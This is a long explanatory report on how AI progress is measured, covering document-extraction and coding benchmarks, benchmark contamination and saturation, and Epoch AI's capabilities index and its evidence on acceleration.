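Specialists also lead at document parsing, which means copying out a whole page, including its tables and formulas, in the right reading order. The most common test is OmniDocBench, whose version 1.6 has 1,651 pages and combines several accuracy measures into a score out of 100. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 86.6 for the general model GPT-5.2 and 95.2 for GLM-OCR, a specialist with 0.9 billion parameters. According to *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-VL, a general model with 235 billion parameters, scored 89.8, and PaddleOCR-VL, a specialist with 0.9 billion, scored 94.2. *ParseBench* (2026) describes small specialists of this kind as offering competitive quality at lower cost.

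Developers of specialist models published most of these comparisons, and the general models in them date from 2025. The gap may well be smaller now.

OmniDocBench is close to saturation, with top scores of 96.87, 96.83 and 96.58 in *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). *FinixDoc* (2026) explains that the benchmark consists mostly of fairly clean documents, for which methods are mature. GLM-OCR scored 85.1 on Wild-OmniDocBench, a harder set.

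*Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) reproduced the pages under poorer physical conditions, such as photographing them at an angle. On these versions, Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.2, while several specialist models scored between 74 and 84. A lead on clean pages evidently doesn't guarantee a lead on pages captured in poorer conditions.

### Long and difficult documents in 2026

The tests so far require extracting a few fields from short documents. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, February 2026) set a harder task. It gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a PDF and a description of the wanted fields, with no examples. Each model had to return all the fields in a single reply in JSON, a strict text format for named fields.

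On credit agreements that averaged 137 pages but had only 13 fields to extract, the OpenAI and Google models got between 81% and 87% of fields right. No model returned a valid reply for any of the seven company financial reports, which had 369 fields to extract.

Many of the failures came from formatting errors or file limits and had little to do with reading. Of the 103 invalid replies across the whole test, 31 had a stray comma that JSON doesn't allow. Another 20 were refusals, because Claude did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. The companies offer a mode that is supposed to guarantee valid output, but it lowered the share of valid replies from 51% to 37%, partly because it rejected complicated lists of fields.

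By November, much longer outputs were possible. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested general models as coding agents, which can write and run programs, reread the document and correct their own output. Despite its name, the benchmark does not build on the one from Ferguson and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 97.5% on 22 of its 100 artificial documents, a group that required an average of about 5,500 values per document. Some of the improvement must come from the tools, since an agent can assemble its answer in a file instead of writing it all in one reply. The two tests also use different documents, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the models themselves improved in nine months.

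An F1 of 97.5% still left errors in 14 of those 22 documents. Over all 100, the results were as follows.

| System | Documents with no errors | F1 | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, as a coding agent | 61% | 93.1% | 41 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra, as a coding agent | 59% | 96.3% | 95 cents |
| LlamaExtract, most expensive setting | 56% | 92.7% | 37 cents |
| Datalab, most accurate setting | 42% | 82.5% | 7 cents |
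| LlamaExtract, a cheaper setting | 38% | 80.6% | 3 cents |

LlamaExtract and Datalab are commercial services built for extraction. The general models were slightly more accurate, but many companies would presumably accept the services' extra errors at three cents a page. Speed also matters. Zhang and colleagues allowed three hours per document, and with a limit of 30 minutes, Opus 5.5 would have extracted only 51% of documents without error.

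Zhang and colleagues work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, but two general models beat it in their results. They made the test hard on purpose by running trial systems on each document and adding difficulties when too many succeeded, so the 61% result doesn't mean that 39% of ordinary invoices would come out wrong. They report that many systems now score above 95% on most older extraction benchmarks.

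The added difficulties were mostly rules buried in the text. In one broadcaster's report, a note on page 9 limits how many points each advertising slot can contribute to a total. A system that fails to apply the limit to a single row gets 21 of the 35 required values wrong, even if it reads every number on the page correctly. Template systems of the 2010s looked for each value in a stored location, so they had no way to apply such a rule.

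### The cost of a new type of document

Accuracy scores don't measure the work people have to do before a system can read its first document, and that work has changed far more than the scores have.

| System | What a new job needed |
|---|---|
| Template systems | A marked-up sample of every layout |
| CloudScan (2017) | About 229,000 training invoices with customers' corrections |
| LayoutLM (2019) | 626 labelled receipts for SROIE, or 149 labelled forms for FUNSD |
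| Donut (2021) | 800 labelled receipts for a public set called CORD; 40,000 for a commercial receipt reader with 81 fields |
| Tuned Qwen2.5-VL (2026) | 2,998 labelled checks and 6 to 14 hours on one graphics processor |
| Prompted GPT-5 (2026) | A few lines naming four fields and their formats |

Donut could also answer questions about documents, but it trained on 40,000 questions with answers for DocVQA, the standard test of that skill. Anyone can now ask a general model such questions without preparing training data.

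Small changes to a job take less work now too. If the accounts department also wants the delivery address from each invoice, someone using a fine-tuned tagger has to mark the address on each training invoice and train the model again, while someone using a general model adds a line to the prompt.

Fine-tuning can also make a general model narrower. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on American checks, then tested it on 400 Indian ones. Its F1 fell from 98% to 59%. Every check in its training data was from 2024, and it output the date 06/05/2024 for all 400 Indian checks.

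Using GPT-5 reduces labelling more than it reduces cost. Patel and colleagues estimated that building a system around their best fine-tuned model would cost $17,000, including $6,000 for labelling at $2 a check. They estimated $5,000 for GPT-5, since someone still has to connect the model to the company's other software. The fine-tuned model also needs a rented processor at $734 a month, while GPT-5 costs 2.5 cents a check. On these figures, the fine-tuned model becomes cheaper over a year at roughly 69,000 checks a month. A company with a few hundred documents of each type would have little reason to fine-tune a model.

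A company also still needs some labelled documents, with the right answers written out, to measure a model's accuracy on its own documents. Ferguson and colleagues' annotators took about eight hours to label each financial report. But testing usually takes far fewer labelled documents than training did.

The number of labelled documents a system needs for a new job is therefore a useful measure of its generality. A more general system needs fewer to reach a given accuracy. By this measure the change since 2017 is very large, though accuracy scores alone can make it look small or even negative. On SROIE, Anvari's general models did worse than a specialist from 2019. But LayoutLM couldn't extract fields from insurance forms until someone had labelled a set of them, while GPT-4.1 got 77% of the fields right with no labelled forms.

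This measure is much less useful for judging the pace of progress. The number of documents required fell from thousands to hundreds and then, for many jobs, to none. It can't fall below zero, so later improvements won't show up in it. The measure is good evidence of a large change between about 2019 and 2025, but not of whether progress has sped up or slowed down since.

### When a high score misleads

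Extraction scores can also make general models look better than they are. FUNSD and SROIE have been public since 2019, so the test documents and their answers may be in the models' training data, a problem called contamination. Patel et al. and Zhang et al. both largely avoided it by generating new documents.

Systems tested on the same dataset may also be scored on different tasks. LayoutLM got 79.3% on FUNSD, and Colakoglu and colleagues report an average of 78.9% on FUNSD for three general models. LayoutLM had to label pieces of text as questions or answers, while the general models had to return the questions together with their answers. The similar scores are therefore almost no evidence that general models have matched the specialist.

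The 78.9% also depends on the scoring. The same three models averaged 41.4% before Colakoglu and colleagues changed the input format, cleaned up the answers and accepted near matches, defined as answers at least 80% similar to the correct one. On the registration forms, accepting near matches alone raised GPT-4o's score from 67% to 75%.

Accepting near matches is reasonable for names, since "Hartley Paper" and "Hartley Paper Ltd" are the same company, but not for numbers. If a system read an invoice total of 1,800.00 as 1,300.00, seven of the eight characters would match and the answer would pass. Colakoglu and colleagues checked 91 near matches by hand and judged 98% of them acceptable, but they counted an answer as unacceptable only if the model had picked the wrong piece of information from the document. One of their examples of an acceptable error is a made-up date of 24 April 1992 where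 the form said 21 April.

Made-up values are probably the most expensive kind of mistake, but F1 penalizes them only slightly more than blanks. If the system in the invoice example had left the due date blank instead of entering a wrong one, its F1 would have been 88.9% instead of 84.2%. The difference is much larger for the accounts department. A clerk can see a blank and fill it in, but a plausible wrong date goes unnoticed and the company pays four weeks early. A wrong account number might lead the company to pay a stranger.

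Anvari traced one such mistake to the character-recognition software, which had read the date 7/6/2016 on a receipt as "7/0z018". The error was obvious in that string, but Qwen2.5-7B turned it into 7/02/2018, a plausible date that was wrong by more than a year.

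## From text prediction to working software, 2018 to 2026

A general model can read a new kind of document without labelled examples because most of its training doesn't use labels. It learns by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and the word that actually comes next is the right answer.

The training program feeds the network a passage, and the network gives a probability to every word that could come next. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more likely. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next word. If the network gives "Paris" a 25% chance after "The capital of France is", the penalty is 1.39. At 50% the penalty is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. The average penalty on text the network has not seen is the pretraining loss, the measure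 on which GPT-4o and o3 were roughly equal.

Predicting varied text well takes many skills, because the next word may depend on a fact about geography, on the French original of an English sentence, or on what a half-written program is supposed to do.

### One model for many tasks

OpenAI's first GPT, published in June 2018, needed fine-tuning on labelled examples for each task. With GPT-2, in February 2019, Alec Radford and colleagues tried skipping that step. To get a summary, they gave the model an article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online write before a short version of a long text, and let it continue. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. But on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored an F1 of 55%, which matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 labelled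 questions.

GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Tom Brown and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. The examples did not change its parameters, so one copy could translate for one user and correct grammar for another. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64% right with no examples, 68% with one and 71% with many.

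GPT-3 often continued a text when the user wanted an answer, so a question might produce a list of similar questions. In early 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fixed much of this with instruction training. They first trained GPT-3 further on good replies that contractors had written to sample instructions. The contractors also ranked several of the model's replies, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce replies that the second model rated highly. People preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, released that November, so some of the improvement that the public noticed came from making existing abilities easier to use.

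Developers built reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes out intermediate steps, and the training program rewards attempts that end in the right answer. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, against 12% for GPT-4o.

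Agents also run tools. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model can then open a file, change it, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

### A function, a contest problem and a repair

In July 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public Python code, and HumanEval, a benchmark to test it. Each of the benchmark's 164 problems gives a function's name and a short description of what it should do, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model writes the function, usually a few lines, and a program runs it on about eight test cases.

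Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 tries per problem, Codex solved about 70% of them at least once. If its chance had been 28.8% on every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them in 100 tries, so it must have had almost no chance on many of the roughly 30% it never solved. In October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 93.7% on the first try.

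DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, attempted problems from Codeforces, a site where programmers compete. A contest problem is up to a page of text, often told as a story, and the hard part is usually finding a method that runs fast enough. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded the 99% or so that failed the sample cases in the problem statement. It grouped the remaining programs by behaviour and submitted at most ten. Across ten contests, it ranked near the middle of the entrants on average. In September 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the leading university contest, where the best human team solved 11.

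Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023. It has 2,294 tasks, each based on a repair that people had made to one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a task works. The model gets a user's report of a problem and the project's code from before the repair. Its change must pass all of the tests, which the model isn't shown. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The projects average more than 400,000 lines of code, so the model first has to find the right place to make a change.

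The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each repair in one go, using files selected by a keyword search. In spring 2024, researchers at Princeton gave GPT-4 Turbo a scaffold called SWE-agent, with commands for searching, editing and running code, and the model solved 12.5%.

The table below lists first and later scores on the main coding tests, including three successors to SWE-bench.

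| Test | What one task consists of | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | A short function written from a description | 28.8% (Codex, July 2021) | 93.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) |
| Programming contests | A puzzle that needs a fast method | Near the middle of the entrants (AlphaCode, February 2022) | 12 of 12 problems (OpenAI, September 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | A repair in a real Python project | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 80.9% (best model, by February 2026) |
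| SWE-Bench Pro | A longer change to a real project | 23.3% (2025) | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A change that the project's maintainer would accept | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Scores on these tests can't be plotted as a single trend. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval but less than 2% of SWE-bench, so a chart that switched from one to the other that year would have shown a collapse. On tests that were hard at the time, Codex scored 28.8% in 2021, GPT-4o scored 33.2% in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the first version of FrontierCode in 2026. Plotted together, these scores would show almost no progress in five years, even though the tasks had gone from writing functions of a few lines to making changes to large projects that their maintainers would accept.

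The order of the tests shows that models can now do much more of a programmer's job. But it can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, because it doesn't measure how much harder it is to repair code than to write a function.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Many tasks in the original SWE-bench had vague descriptions, or tests that a correct repair could fail. To make the benchmark fairer, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the new set as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems. GPT-4o with the same scaffold solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set, a difference caused by the change of test.

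By early 2026 progress on the new version had slowed. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

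The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would be a rise from 90% to 97% of the solvable tasks. Failures on those tasks would have fallen by 69% in those six months, compared with 24% on the full benchmark.

This is a ceiling effect, in which scores level off near the highest a test allows even if the models keep improving. Faults in the test can put that ceiling below 100%, as on ImageNet.

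But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it.

That suggested contamination, since the projects, repairs and discussions about them are all public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three reproduced parts of some problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, produced the exact line of code the human programmer had changed.

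OpenAI's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise, so contamination could in principle explain all of it. But earlier models had probably been trained on much of the same material. If contamination adds five points to every model's score, the scores are too high but the measured rate of progress is still correct. The rate is wrong only when contamination changes from one model to the next. A model trained on more of the answers than its predecessor looks like a sudden advance. If the developer then filters the answers out of the training data, the next model can be better and still score the same, which looks like a plateau.

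Scaffolds cause a similar problem. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself and now labels it "Flawed". It notes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a rise in scores across that date may be partly due to the new scaffold.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks. The second score would be especially useful for judging pace, because it could show whether scores are leveling off because the models are improving more slowly or because the test limits how high they can score.

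### Harder replacements

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks and seemed less contaminated, but it withdrew the recommendation within a few months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, while a separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

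Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. On others, a model may have guessed the hidden requirement or seen the answer in training.

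Scores on the two versions rose during overlapping periods. Someone who followed only Verified in the winter of 2025–26 saw a gain of six points in six months and could have concluded that AI coding had plateaued, while someone who followed only Pro saw a gain of 57 points in eight months and could have concluded that it was improving rapidly. Most of that difference probably comes from where the models stood on each test. Scores usually rise slowly near the bottom and top of a test's range and quickly in the middle. When researchers replace a test on which models score near the top with one on which they score 20 or 30%, scores will usually soon start rising quickly, so steady progress can look like acceleration.

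The next replacement also changed the standard for success, from passing automatic tests to being accepted by maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and would have rejected many that passed the tests. Code that works can still be hard to read, break the project's conventions or change things nobody asked to have changed.

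Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, describes a benchmark built around the maintainer's decision. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the code works and how good the code and its tests are. Fable 5, released that month, scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

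In October, Cognition released a new version of FrontierCode with larger tasks and stricter criteria. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for the same models on both the new version and the previous one, 1.1.

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
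| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points on the older test to 28 on the newer one, though neither model had changed. If Kimi K3 were last year's best model and Opus 5.5 this year's, the year's progress would look nearly three times as fast on the newer test. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a stake in what counts as good code, but that doesn't change the point that the size of a gap depends on the test.

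The best score in November 2026 was higher again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 49.1% for that model on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and gives no score for any version of SWE-bench. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing, the models helped the company's engineers move software to new systems in projects that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also reports that the models wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. HumanEval tests functions of only a few lines, so it doesn't measure the ability to do work of this size.

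Other recent tests give agents different kinds of work. In Meta's ProgramBench, from May 2026, an agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite (Vetto, *ProgramBench Vetted*). SWE-CoWork, from November, puts agents in a simulated software company, where 26 simulated colleagues each know part of what a task requires and sometimes contradict each other. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their 101 assignments. The share of assignments fully completed, like the share of invoices with no errors, is a much stricter measure, and it will probably stay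 low for some time and then rise quickly, even if the models improve steadily.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Outside programming, the most quoted gain of the past two years is in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields. Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper, where OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic listed a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

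The models in the 2025 paper answered without help, while Fable 5.2 had tools, which on this exam usually means web search and a way to run code. The 66-point rise therefore doesn't measure model improvement alone. In July 2025, xAI reported that its model Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, a difference of about 13 points. Even if tools added twice as much to Fable 5.2's score, it would still have scored about 48% without them, so most of the rise is very likely due to better models.

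Safeguards can also change a score by making a model refuse questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in outside testing and refused 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. If the testers counted the refusals as wrong, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right.

The 8% was low partly by design, because Phan and colleagues tested candidate questions on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. The starting score was therefore lower than it would have been on expert questions in general, and some of the early rise would have occurred even if later models were no better, because they had not been used in the filtering. The exam also has errors in its answers. The research organisation FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text questions in chemistry and biology.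 The other subjects may have fewer errors, but 74.2% could be closer to the highest score that correct answers can earn than it looks.

### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful test in 18 months, and much the same has happened to many other tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most taken from the reports that AI companies publish with their models.

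For each benchmark they took the scores of the top five models and compared the gap between first and fifth with the gap that chance could produce. With s₁ and s₅ as the two scores and SE as the standard error of the difference between them, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index is 1 if the five models are tied, which makes R zero, and close to 0 if the gap is large compared with chance. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more.

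The estimate that about half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. A standard error normally shrinks with the number of questions, n. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of n instead to keep the largest from dominating. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, their method counts only 20 questions, which gives a standard error of 10 points and an index of 0.86, or highly saturated. With all 400 questions, the standard error is 2.3 points and the index is 0.05, which is low. When they repeated the analysis with the full n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks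 are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that half of them are saturated.

The index can also be high while models are still improving. It takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% would count as saturated just like five at 95%. And if five companies improve at the same pace, their models' scores can all rise while staying close together.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though that trend was too weak on its own to rule out chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the formula works: more questions mean a smaller standard error. This also reflects a real advantage of larger tests, which can detect small differences between models.

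Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age, although age differences still make that comparison uncertain. Other features made no clear difference. Tests that require a written answer saturated about as much as multiple-choice tests, and questions built from templates resisted saturation about as well as questions written one by one. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

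Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Secrecy mainly protects against contamination, so a private test will still saturate once the best models can answer nearly all of its questions.

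## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, so a long record of progress has to combine several of them, but their scores aren't directly comparable. To combine them, Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives each model a single score. GPT-4 scored 122 on the index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

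### How the index joins tests

The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a more capable model should score higher.

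The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI compares capability to a chess player's Elo rating. Two players who have never met can still be compared if both have played the same third person, and the index links models in a similar way. Suppose three models have these scores on two tests:

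| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 73% |

Solving the formula for C − D gives ln(odds) / α, where the odds are those of a right answer. If both tests have a slope (α) of 0.1, a score of 50% on either one means the model's capability equals the test's difficulty. A score of 73% puts capability 10 points above difficulty, 88% puts it 20 points above, and 27% puts it 10 points below.

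Old is therefore level with the easy test, and Middle is 20 points above it. Middle is 10 points below the hard test, so the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one. New is 10 points above the hard test, which puts it 40 points above Old, although the two have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 98% for New on the easy test and 5% for Old on the hard one.

If the hard test instead has a slope of 0.2, the same scores on it stand for half as many points. Middle is then 5 points below the hard test, New is 5 points above it, and New's lead over Old shrinks from 40 points to 30. If the three models came out a year apart, the first slope gives steady progress of 20 points a year, while the second gives a slowdown from 20 points to 10. Any claim that progress has sped up or slowed down therefore depends on getting the slopes right.

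Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a program to search for the values that best reproduce all the scores. A test gets a steep slope if models that score similarly on other tests get very different scores on it.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats the index as what Stevens called an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts. In theory, according to the FAQ, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend means faster or slower progress.

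The scores are estimates and can change with the method used to calculate them. Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four results between 10% and 90%, because a result near either end gives little information about how far the model is from the test's difficulty. In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) recommends this method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* because its estimates of uncertainty are better justified. The switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

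Some scores have moved more than that. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that perfect scores are a particular problem. The formula can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters 99.9% instead. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% would by itself put a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 46 points above.

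### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI found, using scores from 1 September 2026, that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024. Other models had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch drew each trend through the models that set a record when they came out: 13 reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and 10 others from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. In September 2024 the reasoning trend was nearly 5 points above the other trend, so reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster rise.

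But the models without reasoning did not improve steadily. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set the next record in February 2024 with only 126.5. A year later GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. The faster rise therefore began about six months before the first reasoning model came out. Todd reports that Epoch once dated the faster trend to early 2024.

The first year may look slow partly because the data is poor. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and if its true capability was near the bottom of that range, the first year looks much less flat. Epoch also starts the line at GPT-4, which was itself a large advance. A version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scores 113, about 13 points below GPT-4. If the first GPT-3.5, from March 2022, was about as capable, then progress in the year before GPT-4 was nearly as fast as in a typical year since 2024, and the slow period lasted only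 about a year.

Measured against the same trend, progress has recently looked slow and then fast. In mid-August 2026 the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, 2 points below the reasoning line. On November 9 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 6 points above the line and about five months ahead of it. That was at the top of Epoch's 90% range for a new record on that date (164 to 174), so it was surprising but not impossible, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point. The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, was above the trend with a score of 169 but roughly on it with Lee's 166.

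### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's most careful case for an acceleration is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics tests, and another from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure's record, with y as capability and t as time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
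|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | The pace is constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Reasoning models brought a jump and a new pace |
| A line with at most one bend | The data choose the date of the bend | The pace changed once, or never |
| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
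| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace keeps rising, as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still be useless for prediction, so Epoch tested the curves on data left out of the fitting. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record, such as the ECI scores up to June 2024, and measured its prediction error over the next six months. They repeated the test, adding one model to the early part each time, until they reached the end of the record. Because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, they also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held for all four.

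Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. That result relies partly on hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have known to draw a second line for a kind of model that wasn't public yet.

Several of the other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines. The two lines imply that the pace rose once and has been constant since, while the exponential and hyperbolic curves imply that it is still rising. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress on these measures sped up around 2024, but very little evidence that it is still speeding up.

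A single straight line fitted the WeirdML scores best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace might not show up in it.

Epoch adds that the three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which AI companies have deliberately worked on. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It may not have sped up across all of programming either, since WeirdML is also a programming test.

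Alexander Barry, who worked on the study and then joined Epoch to run the ECI, wrote in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that there was now enough evidence of an acceleration with reasoning models "for this to be pretty conclusive". That seems fair for mathematics and most programming, but it is too strong for AI in general, since the study contains almost nothing outside those two areas.

### Where to break the line

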